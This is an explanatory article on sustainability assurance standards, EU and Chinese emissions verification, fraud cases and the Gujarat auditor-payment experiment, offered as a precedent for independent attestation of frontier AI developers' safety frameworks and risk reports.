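# Mandatory sustainability assurance as a precedent for attesting AI safety disclosures

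## Limited and reasonable assurance explained

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents about the dangers of their products. A frontier AI framework sets out how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A risk report describes the risks the developer finds in one model and explains why it judges them acceptable. Governments are beginning to want outsiders to check these documents. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

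It is not obvious what such an auditor can responsibly sign, because a risk report rests heavily on the developer's own judgment and much of it concerns events that have not happened. Sustainability auditors already face this problem. Companies ask them to attest to estimates of emissions at suppliers the companies do not control, judgments about which issues matter enough to report, and targets for dates decades away. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022 requires many large companies to obtain such attestation. Drawing lessons from this experience first requires some terms from accounting.

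### The parts of an engagement

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence on information that someone else has prepared and states a conclusion about it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the main rules. Its *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) lists what every engagement needs: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

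When a power company publishes its carbon dioxide emissions for last year, the company is the preparer. The practitioner is the person or firm that checks the figure, and the users are the investors, regulators and others who will rely on it. The subject matter is the emissions themselves, and the information is the published figure and the notes around it. The criteria are the benchmarks for measuring and reporting the emissions, including which plants and gases count and what method of measurement to use. Evidence might include meter readings and fuel invoices. After checking the figure, the practitioner signs a conclusion, called the attestation.

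Without criteria, a practitioner has no way to call a disclosure wrong. The IAASB's standard for sustainability assurance, ISSA 5000, defines a misstatement by reference to them. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) gives the definition as a difference between what the company disclosed and what it would have disclosed had it applied the criteria properly. Misstatements include omissions and information that obscures the disclosure.

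Two related kinds of work do not fit this pattern. In a direct engagement, the practitioner both measures the subject matter and draws the conclusion, so there is no statement by another party to attest. ISSA 5000 does not cover direct engagements. Consulting usually has no user except the client. By that standard, a developer that pays outsiders to probe a model and keeps the findings to itself has received advice rather than assurance.

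ISSA 5000 applies only to sustainability information. For most other subjects, the IAASB keeps an older general standard in use, *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000), according to its *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000*. A practitioner attesting an AI risk report under IAASB rules would therefore work from ISAE 3000.

### When a practitioner may accept the work

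Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner has to establish that it can succeed. The first condition is that the criteria, the benchmarks used for measurement, are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. IAASB guidance illustrates the difficulty with customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by repeat purchases within three months. These measures can give different results for the same customers. Under ISSA 5000, a practitioner may presume that criteria are suitable if they are set out in law, or if a recognised body set them through a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. The presumption does not apply to criteria that the company wrote for itself.

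Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. This rule matters a good deal for new fields, because a practitioner faced with vague or self-serving criteria cannot solve the problem by offering only limited assurance.

The practitioner must also expect to obtain the evidence. Management has to agree to hand over all the relevant information it knows of and to give unrestricted access to its staff. The practitioner must decline the engagement if the client's terms would restrict the work so much that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a conclusion.

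The standard also sets a broader test, called rational purpose, under which the engagement as a whole should be useful to its readers and should not mislead them. This test matters especially for the engagement's scope. IAASB guidance describes a mining company that reports on its contribution to the UN's development goals but omits the goal on life below water, although its production processes could be contaminating water sources. A practitioner who knew nothing about mining might attest the reporting on the remaining goals without asking why that one was left out.

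If these conditions are not met and the client cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must refuse the engagement unless the law requires it. In that case the practitioner may go ahead but may not claim to have followed ISSA 5000. A legislature can therefore compel an engagement that professional standards would have ruled out, but the criteria or evidence would still be missing.

### Two levels of assurance

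Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is the higher level and the one used in financial audits. Limited assurance involves less work and leads to a more cautiously worded conclusion.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Mostly questions to staff and checks of trends and ratios; fewer items examined | Closer tests of individual records and, often, of internal controls; more outside evidence |
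| Remaining risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptable in the circumstances, but greater than for reasonable assurance | Acceptably low, never zero |
| Form of the conclusion | Nothing came to our attention to make us believe that the report departs materially from the criteria | In our opinion the report complies with the criteria in all material respects |
| What a reader may infer | The practitioner looked, to the extent described, and found no sign of a material misstatement | The practitioner gathered enough evidence to state that the report meets the criteria |

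IAASB guidance gives the example of a food producer whose emissions have fallen. Management explains that a lockdown cut production. However, the company makes tinned and dry food, and a member of the practitioner's team suspects that people bought more of it during lockdown. The sales records confirm this, so the team may ask for inventory records to find out how sales rose while production fell. In limited assurance, answers from staff make up a larger share of the evidence, so the work depends a good deal on someone questioning plausible explanations like this one.

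Even under limited assurance, a practitioner who finds signs of a material misstatement must investigate until the evidence shows either that a misstatement is unlikely or that there is one. Limited and reasonable assurance differ in how thoroughly the practitioner checks before any such signs appear.

The rules don't fix how much work limited assurance requires. The assurance must be "meaningful", which the IAASB explains as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential. It can range from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, and no set amount of testing is required. Two companies can therefore publish the same guarded conclusion even though their practitioners did very different amounts of work. For this reason, a limited assurance report must summarize what the practitioner did, and readers need that summary to judge how much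 confidence the conclusion justifies.

Under ISAE 3000, the minimum level of assurance that is meaningful to users also rises with the consequences they would face from a wrong conclusion, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. This matters more for AI safety disclosures, which deal with catastrophic risk, than for most sustainability reports. However, the evidence needed for reasonable assurance may not exist.

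### What the practitioner can conclude

A practitioner with no material objection gives an unmodified conclusion, often called a clean one. Otherwise, the type of conclusion depends on what the problem is and how widespread it is.

Suppose a company reports the emissions of twelve plants but has lost the fuel records for one that is large enough to matter. The practitioner gives a qualified conclusion, which says that the report is sound except for the possible effects of the missing records. If the company has lost the records for ten plants, the practitioner issues a disclaimer and gives no conclusion. Suppose instead that the records are intact and show that the company left one plant out of the report. The conclusion is again qualified, this time because of a known error. If the company left out ten, the practitioner gives an adverse conclusion, which means that the report as a whole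 does not meet the criteria.

An adverse conclusion means that the report is wrong, while a disclaimer means only that the practitioner could not tell whether it is. Readers sometimes confuse these two severe outcomes.

An emphasis of matter is milder. The practitioner draws attention to something the company has already disclosed, because readers need it to understand the rest of the report, and makes clear that the conclusion stands. For example, a company might state on page 90 that its estimate of supplier emissions could be out by half, and the practitioner can point readers to that sentence. The practitioner can do this only for matters disclosed in the report. If the company had left out the uncertainty and the omission was material, the practitioner would have to modify the conclusion.

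### The audit risk model

Auditors use a simple piece of arithmetic to think about how much checking is enough. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants, defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the financial statements contain a material misstatement. Three risks combine to produce it:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

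Inherent risk is how prone the information is to material misstatement before anyone applies controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch the misstatement. Detection risk is the chance that the practitioner's procedures miss it as well. The practitioner can assess the first two but directly influences only the third, so in planning the work the useful form is:

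detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

If inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.5, their product is 0.4, so about 40 out of 100 such reports reach the practitioner with a material misstatement. With a target audit risk of 5%, the allowable detection risk is 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5%, which means the practitioner can miss 5 of the 40. Raising the target to 20% raises the allowable detection risk to 0.20 ÷ 0.4, or 50%, and the number the practitioner can miss to 20.

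Sample sizes illustrate the gap between limited and reasonable assurance. If a misstatement appears in one of every twenty records and the practitioner will recognise it on sight, a random sample of 41 records from a large set will miss it about 12% of the time, and a sample of 14 will miss it just under 50% of the time.

These percentages are illustrations; the standards do not set 5% for reasonable assurance or 20% for limited assurance, and limited assurance covers a range. The IAASB considers that the level of assurance ordinarily cannot be quantified. However, *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, includes a worked table at 5% that splits detection risk into two factors, one for analytical procedures and one for detailed tests. The PCAOB describes the model as an aid that some auditors find helpful when planning, not a formula that covers every relevant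 factor.

The audit risk model multiplies inherent, control and detection risk as if they were independent. Managers who are determined to hide something raise all three at once, so the model understates the risk in that case. It is still useful for showing what happens in an unfamiliar field. When nobody knows how often a certain kind of report goes wrong, and the company's controls are new, a cautious practitioner sets both inherent and control risk at 1. To meet a 5% target, the practitioner must then reduce detection risk to 5%, relying entirely on their own evidence.

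### Attesting a statement and certifying an outcome

Even the higher level of assurance concerns the report, and an accurate report can describe poor performance. IFAC says a financial auditor's opinion "does not assure, for example, the future viability of the entity", or that management has run it well. A company can go bankrupt after a clean and correct audit. Similarly, a heavy polluter that measures its pollution properly should receive an unmodified conclusion.

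ISSA 5000 covers the case where management itself states, and properly describes, that its sustainability information contains a material misstatement. If the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion on management's statement, the practitioner gives an unqualified conclusion and adds an emphasis of matter. The conclusion is unqualified because management's statement is true, even though the underlying information is wrong.

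An assurance conclusion can cover outcomes, but only if the criteria do. For example, ISAE 3000 allows a practitioner to attest a company's statement that it complies with a law. If that law caps emissions from a chimney, the conclusion gives readers some information about the emissions themselves. Criteria of that sort are hard to write for AI safety, partly because, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

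The distinction between limited and reasonable assurance is especially hard to apply to a risk report, because the report's main claim is the developer's own judgment that the model's risks are acceptable. A practitioner may be able to check that the developer ran the tests it describes, that the published scores match the logs, and that the report includes unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. It is a separate judgment whether this evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. A practitioner who has checked only the tests and the scores should word the conclusion so that readers cannot take it as an endorsement of the developer's judgment.

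## Greenhouse gas verification, from metered plants to supply chain estimates

European power stations and factories have needed verified emissions figures since 2005, so greenhouse gases have a longer assurance record than most sustainability topics. Some emissions are much harder to measure than others. A power station can calculate its emissions from a gas meter, while a clothing retailer has to estimate emissions from thousands of farms and factories in its supply chain. Both report in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

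### A year in the EU Emissions Trading System

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) limits the total emissions of power stations, heavy industry, airlines and, since 2024, shipping. Operators must surrender one allowance for every tonne they emit. Because an operator could save money on allowances by understating its emissions, the EU requires reasonable assurance on the annual emissions report.

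The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* sets out the yearly cycle. Before the year begins, the operator writes a monitoring plan that lists the plant's emission sources and how it will measure each one, and the national authority approves the plan. The operator follows the plan through the calendar year, compiles a report, has an accredited verifier check it, and submits it by 31 March. The operator surrenders the allowances by 30 September. Ireland's environmental regulator, the EPA, also requires an improvement report by 30 June from any operator whose verifier has unresolved findings.

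In 2024, only 274 installations in the EU carbon market, 3.2% of the total, had continuous emissions monitors (European Commission, 2025). Most of the others calculate their emissions, typically by multiplying the amount of fuel they burn by its energy content and by the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. EU rules set tiers that limit the uncertainty of each input, and plants emitting more than 50,000 tonnes a year must meet the strictest tier for their major sources.

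In 2024, 97 of the very largest installations, about one in six, did not meet the top tier for at least one input. The authority allows this only if the operator shows that the top tier is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. The verifier therefore knows from the start how much imprecision the authority has accepted.

### What the verifier does

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets out the verifier's duties. Before signing a contract, the verifier estimates how long the work will take, and the contract must let it charge for extra time if the data are worse than expected. Without that clause, a verifier on a fixed fee would lose money by investigating an error.

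The verifier then plans its tests with a version of the audit risk model. It traces the data from the original meter readings to the published total, repeats calculations and compares the figures with outside sources. For airlines, it checks the list of flights against air traffic data such as Eurocontrol's.

A site visit can reveal what the records leave out. If the operator never listed a diesel generator in its monitoring plan, the generator's fuel will be missing from otherwise accurate records, and someone has to walk round the plant to notice it. Verifiers may skip the visit only at simple or hard-to-reach sites, such as a smaller plant that burns nothing but natural gas measured by a billing meter. They must visit in their first year with a client and whenever they have not visited in the previous two years.

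A reviewer who took no part in the verification then checks the file. The verifier either declares the emissions report satisfactory or states why it cannot, for example because the operator left a material misstatement uncorrected or could not supply enough evidence. The regulation has no equivalent of the qualified conclusion.

When a plant's emissions report fails verification or is never submitted, the authority makes its own conservative estimate of the emissions. According to the European Commission, authorities in 12 countries did so for 62 installations in 2024. An operator therefore cannot expect to profit from losing its fuel records. A company that receives a disclaimer on its sustainability report faces no such automatic consequence.

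### Materiality at a 600,000-tonne plant

The regulation sets the materiality threshold at 5% of reported emissions for most plants and at 2% for those emitting more than 500,000 tonnes a year. A plant that reports 600,000 tonnes has a threshold of 12,000 tonnes. At €75 per allowance, a price the Commission uses to value one of its climate funds, allowances for 12,000 tonnes are worth €900,000. A plant emitting exactly 500,000 tonnes is still subject to the 5% rate, so its threshold is 25,000 tonnes, more than twice that of the larger plant.

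The verifier adds errors together. Suppose the operator of the 600,000-tonne plant left out a backup boiler that emitted 7,000 tonnes and used an outdated emission factor that understated emissions by another 6,000. Each error is below the 12,000-tonne threshold, but their 13,000-tonne total exceeds it. The verifier may also treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or circumstances. The operator must correct every misstatement that the verifier reports to it, including those below the 2% threshold.

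The regulation's definition of a misstatement excludes measurement uncertainty that the monitoring rules permit. If the approved plan allows an uncertainty of 1.5% in the amount of gas burned, the plant's true emissions could be about 9,000 tonnes above or below the reported figure without anyone having made a mistake. The verifier checks whether the operator can prove that its meters stay within the limit.

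### Accreditation and penalties

Operators hire their own verifiers, which creates risks that the next section examines. The EU tries to limit those risks by regulating the verifiers. A national accreditation body assesses each firm against the EU rules and two international standards, and the firm may verify reports only in the industries its accreditation covers. It may not verify a plant whose monitoring plan or emissions report it helped to write. A lead auditor who has verified the same plant for five years in a row must then stop verifying it for three years.

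For 2024 the European Commission counted 94 accredited verifiers for installations and 17 for airlines. Accreditation bodies suspended one verifier that year, reduced the scope of two others and withdrew no accreditations.

Operators that surrender too few allowances pay €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owe the allowances. A shortfall of 12,000 tonnes would cost at least €1.2 million on top of the allowances. In 2024 national authorities fined 31 installations for failing to cover their reported emissions, while operators responsible for over 99% of emissions met their obligations on time.

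The 99% figure mostly measures whether operators handed in allowances for the emissions they reported, so it would be just as high if many of the reports were wrong. Similarly, one suspension among about a hundred verifiers could reflect good work or light supervision. Better evidence would be how often government inspectors find a material error in a report that a verifier had passed.

### Falsified coal data in China

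China opened its national carbon market in July 2021, starting with the power sector. According to China Daily, it covered 2,162 enterprises and 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Outside firms checked the emissions reports, as in Europe, but within months the environment ministry was investigating fraud.

The weak point in verifying a coal plant's emissions was the carbon content of its fuel, which a laboratory has to measure from samples. If a plant burns a million tonnes of coal that is 55% carbon, and all the carbon burns, it emits about 2.02 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, because each tonne of carbon forms 44/12 tonnes of the gas. A laboratory report that gives the carbon content as 50% lowers the calculated emissions by about 183,000 tonnes, or 9%, although the plant's actual emissions are the same.

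In March 2022 the ministry publicly accused four firms, and S&P Global (2022) reported the details. According to the ministry:

- Zhongtan Nengtou, a consultancy, forged coal test reports and advised power companies to submit fake samples. Its contracts promised to turn clients' losses on allowances into profits.
- Liaoning Dongmei, a testing institute, issued carbon content reports with false dates.
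- SinoCarbon, which verified emissions reports, had them signed by people who had not done the verification, and it overlooked fraudulent tests.
- Qingdao Xinuo, also a verifier, "mainly walked around and took pictures" on site. It also stated that it had checked original laboratory records when there were none.

SinoCarbon replied that quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that power companies had deceived it with falsified documents. The other three did not respond to S&P Global's questions. One of the four later complained that the government had exaggerated, and the ministry rejected the complaint, according to Carbon Pulse's *China’s environmental regulator rejects company plea over emission data fraud accusations*.

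Routine verification did not uncover these cases. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* traces them to reports about Zhongtan Nengtou in July 2021, after which the ministry set up 31 working groups to examine coal sampling and production data at power companies and the firms that served them. Verification was compulsory throughout, but the requirement guaranteed only that each plant would have a verification report.

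Penalties were small. Anhui province fined one company 20,000 yuan for false data, whereas the false laboratory result in the example above would be worth about 9 million yuan at an illustrative price of 50 yuan per allowance. Despite such false data, S&P Global put compliance in the market's first period at 94.5%, which is a good reason not to read Europe's 99% compliance rate as a measure of accuracy.

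Caixin's *Systemic Issues in China's Fledgling Carbon Market Put Brakes on Expansion* (2022) reported that the fraud had made the authorities hesitant to open the market to other industries. The state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported that by October 2023 officials had a firmer legal basis for pursuing agencies responsible for fraudulent carbon data.

### The conditions for reasonable assurance at a plant

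A European verifier can give reasonable assurance largely because the authority settles the hardest questions before the year begins. It approves a monitoring plan that specifies which sources count, how the operator must measure them and how much uncertainty is acceptable. Without an approved plan, the verifier may conclude that it cannot give an opinion.

Verification is also easier because the emissions have already happened and left records. Outsiders with no stake in the result often hold matching records, such as the gas supplier's bills to the plant. The permitted uncertainty is usually too small to hide a material error. The verifier can enter the site, and the authority can examine the verifier's file afterwards.

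Chinese power plants met several of these conditions. They burned a measurable fuel in a fixed place, and the reporting year was over. But the figure for the fuel's carbon content depended on samples that the plants supplied and on certificates that a dishonest laboratory could misdate or invent. A scheme therefore needs accreditation, inspections and heavy penalties as well as good meters. They affect whether anyone can believe a signed statement, though they don't make emissions easier to measure.

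A frontier AI developer would probably find it hardest to supply records held by a disinterested party. The developer usually runs the tests, keeps the logs and writes the risk report, and no outside party has its own copy of the records the way a gas supplier does for a plant's fuel use.

The EU limits verification to completed events even where its rules deal with plans. Under a June 2025 amendment, verifiers wait until the relevant five-year period has ended, then give reasonable assurance that operators have achieved the milestones in their climate-neutrality plans. The amendment's recitals appear in Europalov's *Kvotedirektivet om handel med CO2-kvoter* (2025).

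### From one plant to a whole company

Investors and regulators often want emissions figures for a company as a whole. Companies usually sort these into three scopes defined by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules. Scope 1 covers direct emissions, such as those from a company's own boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, mainly electricity. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of its products.

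The same tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in several companies' inventories. Emissions from a steelworks are scope 1 for the steelmaker and scope 3 for a carmaker that buys the steel. The steelmaker has fuel records, while the carmaker may have only an invoice for the steel. The carmaker's figure would be much more reliable if every supplier had its own emissions verified and passed the result on.

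The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism puts a carbon price on some imported goods, such as steel and cement. For goods imported from 2026, a verifier must check the embedded emissions when the importer relies on actual values, according to the European Commission. Most supply chains have no similar requirement.

Two standards have dominated assurance of company-wide emissions inventories. Accountants have generally used ISAE 3410, the IAASB's standard for greenhouse gas statements, while many engineering and certification firms use ISO 14064-3. Both allow limited or reasonable assurance. ISAE 3410 requires practitioners to warn readers that any greenhouse gas figure is inherently uncertain, partly because the science behind emission factors is incomplete.

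ISO 14064-3 separates verification of past emissions from validation of the assumptions behind a claim about the future. Before a forestry project starts, a validator might examine whether its assumed rate of tree growth is reasonable. Years later, a verifier can check how much the trees grew. The separate names make it harder for a reader to mistake a reasonable assumption for a measured result.

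The IAASB will withdraw ISAE 3410 when ISSA 5000 takes effect, for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions Sustainability Assurance* (2025). Practitioners may continue to use a local version of ISAE 3410 where national law requires it, but they cannot claim to have followed the IAASB's standards unless they also apply ISSA 5000.

### When the uncertainty exceeds the threshold

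A manufacturer might report 10,000 tonnes of emissions under scope 1, 20,000 under scope 2 and 400,000 under scope 3. A 5% threshold on the total of 430,000 tonnes would be 21,500 tonnes. If the company knows its scope 3 emissions only to within 30%, the true figure could be up to 120,000 tonnes higher or lower than reported, which is more than five times the threshold.

A single threshold on the total can also miss large errors in the smaller figures. The company could omit all 10,000 tonnes of its scope 1 emissions and still be well under the 21,500-tonne threshold. A practitioner would do better to set a separate threshold for each scope. At 5%, these would be 500 tonnes for scope 1, 1,000 for scope 2 and 20,000 for scope 3.

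Separate thresholds do not address the 120,000 tonnes, but a practitioner may still be able to sign such a figure responsibly if the criteria allow estimates. A misstatement is a departure from the criteria, so a careful estimate can be free of misstatement and still be far from the truth.

Suppose the company calculated the 400,000 tonnes by multiplying €200 million of purchases by an industry average of 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per euro. The criteria allow this method, the company applied it correctly, and it disclosed the 30% range. Years later, better data show that the true figure was 500,000 tonnes. The original report contained no misstatement, because the company did what the criteria required with the information it had.

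If the company forgot one subsidiary and its purchases were actually €220 million, the same method would give 440,000 tonnes. The report would then contain a misstatement of 40,000 tonnes, twice the scope 3 threshold. The corrected figure would still be within the disclosed range of 280,000 to 520,000 tonnes, but the roughness of an estimate doesn't excuse an identifiable error.

The practitioner therefore tests how the company made the estimate. They check whether it includes every subsidiary's purchases, whether the emission factors match the materials, countries and year, and whether the company had a good reason for any change in method and told readers about it. They can also make an independent estimate, for example from tonnes of steel bought instead of money spent, and investigate if the two results are far apart. The practitioner checks the 30% uncertainty too. If a fair analysis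 of the data would have given 50%, the company has misstated the uncertainty even if 400,000 is the best single estimate.

Bias is harder to catch than a missing subsidiary. Suppose published studies support emission factors of 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 kilograms per euro. If a company switches from 2.0 to 1.6 in the year its emissions target falls due, its reported emissions fall by 20%, from 400,000 to 320,000 tonnes, even though its suppliers have changed nothing. Each factor may be defensible by itself, so the practitioner has to look at the timing of the choice and at whether the company's other judgments also lower its reported emissions.

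Limited assurance does not solve the problem, because the estimate is just as uncertain and the materiality threshold is the same. It may be all that a company can obtain when suppliers will not share their records, but practitioners should not use it to sign off on a figure they consider unsupportable.

A clean conclusion on a figure this loose can still be useful, depending on what the reader wants to know. Even at the bottom of its range, scope 3 is more than nine times scopes 1 and 2 combined, so an investor can safely conclude that the company's main exposure lies with its suppliers. But the investor cannot tell whether suppliers' emissions fell by 5% last year. If the company used the same factor in both years, much of the error may cancel out, but the reported change then follows spending, so a company that negotiated a 5% discount on its steel would appear to have cut its emissions.

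The EU has taken another approach to the warming that aircraft cause through soot, water vapour and other effects besides carbon dioxide. These effects depend partly on the weather, and the European Commission is building official software to calculate them. Under the June 2025 amendment, a report counts as verified automatically if the software fills in all of it and the airline doesn't supply or change any data. Airlines that enter their own data need a verifier. Regulators have in effect made the choice of model part of the criteria, so the verifier can concentrate on the inputs. The officials who approved the model remain responsible for its quality, and a verified report is not evidence that the model is good.

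### Restated figures and assurance

Companies sometimes revise figures they have already published, and researchers use these restatements as a rough guide to how reliable the original figures were. In *Restatement of CSR Reports*, Pinnuck, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) studied corporate social responsibility reports from 2006 to 2013 by the Global Fortune 250, a group of the world's largest companies. About 37% of the reports contained restatements, and the rate rose from 29% in 2006 to 53% in 2013. Sustainability reporting was mostly voluntary during this period. The study covered quantitative sustainability data in general, so these are not error rates for emissions.

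They are not simple error rates either, because a company restates both when it finds a mistake and when it adopts a better method. If the manufacturer above replaced its industry average with data from its suppliers, it might revise last year's 400,000 tonnes to 340,000 so that readers could compare the two years. The original figure could still have met the criteria in force at the time.

Pinnuck and colleagues found that restatements were more common among companies that had paid for assurance, though one might expect fewer. Assurance may expose errors that would otherwise stay hidden, or companies that take reporting seriously may be more likely both to hire a practitioner and to correct their mistakes. Because the companies chose whether to buy assurance, the association cannot show which explanation is right.

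Michelon, Patten and Romi (2018), in *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices*, proposed that because sustainability assurance was a young market with vague standards, practitioners could demonstrate their usefulness by finding things to restate. In their sample of US firms, assurance was associated with restatements too small to be material. When they separated providers by type, only assurance by consultants was significantly associated with these small corrections and with changes of method.

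This pattern could mean that some providers used restatements to win business. More innocently, it could mean that consultants, who often know the technical subject well, suggested better methods and caught minor errors. The study provides some support for the commercial explanation but does not rule out the innocent one.

A practitioner cannot judge the inherent risk of a sustainability report from the number of restatements. A low number may mean that the figures are accurate or that nobody checked them, and a high number may mean that the data are poor or that the company is improving its methods. Someone independent has to measure again to find out how often assured figures are wrong.

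## An experiment on who pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat

In 2009 and 2010, four economists worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to send engineers to take second readings at factories that private auditors had just visited. For half of the factories, they also changed who chose and paid the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors often invented readings when the factory hired them, and did so much less under the new arrangement.

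### The old audit market

The Gujarat High Court created the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules were strict on paper, similar to those for Europe's accredited verifiers. Audit teams needed qualified staff and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. A plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

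Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, roughly $480 at the time, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant would cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors very likely skipped some samples. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the board never acted on them. In 2010 the High Court refused and ordered the board to use the data, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

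### The reformed audits

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them textile factories. A lottery placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
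- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

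To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings were spread. They then averaged the gaps for water and for air:

score = (average water gap + average air gap) ÷ 2

A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average, and a score of −0.3 meant that the readings were 0.3 standard deviations too low.

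Near the end of the second year, engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. They did not warn those plants' auditors or pass the results to the board, so these checks measured how truthful the ordinary audits were.

### False readings just below the limit

Boiler smoke provides the clearest example. The legal limit for particulate matter, the small particles and droplets in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit, so the bunching in the auditors' reports was not simply the result of plants spending just enough on filters to pass.

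The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Many auditors probably saved the cost of measuring and wrote down a figure that would pass without attracting attention. An auditor who only wanted to please clients would have had no reason to make a clean plant look worse.

The pattern held for both air and water pollutants. The shares below are approximate and are derived from the researchers' regression estimates for the last season of audits.

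| Share of readings | Engineers' back-checks | Auditors' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, old system | 56% | 85% |
| Within the limit, reformed system | 62% | 67% |
| Just below the limit, old system | 10% | 37% |
| Just below the limit, reformed system | 9% | 18% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance from about 29 to about 5 in every 100 readings, a drop of roughly 80%.

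In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system, where its incentives were different, so a few bad firms cannot explain the old readings.

Around three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could make the comparison misleading if the dirtiest plants were the ones that didn't file. The researchers therefore gave more weight to plants that resembled the missing ones. This reduced the estimated fall in false reports of compliance from 23 percentage points to 19.

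### The plants' own emissions

About six months after the last audit visits, a survey team measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. That is a sizeable reduction because readings varied so widely. For one common measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, against a limit of 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%, a figure that does not appear in the original article. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

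The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the board's inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

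This result is less secure than the one on false reporting. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimated the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

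### How much depended on who paid

Every plant in the treatment group received all the reforms, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of no longer having the client pay the auditor. The researchers expected the reforms to depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the sampling. If auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still help them win clients. And the old fee would not have covered the laboratory work, even with random assignment.

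Some evidence suggests that checking mattered by itself. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old system. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also reported more accurately at plants that still hired and paid them. The researchers call this second finding tentative, but if it is right, checking can provide some of the benefit even when the client pays the auditor.

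Defenders of client-paid assurance usually begin with reputation. If an auditor is known for selling clean reports, nobody believes them, so they are worth little to clients. In a companion study, the economists who ran the Gujarat experiment found some evidence that more accurate auditors commanded higher prices even there. They accept that reputation works better where a few large firms dominate, as in financial auditing. But they cite recent US history as evidence that even very concentrated markets do not reliably keep reporting honest without oversight.

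Liability to investors for false reports also gives auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients, whereas the auditors in Gujarat mainly risked losing their certification. But investors who sue must prove that the report was wrong, which is much easier for a missing boiler than for a poor judgment about which risks matter.

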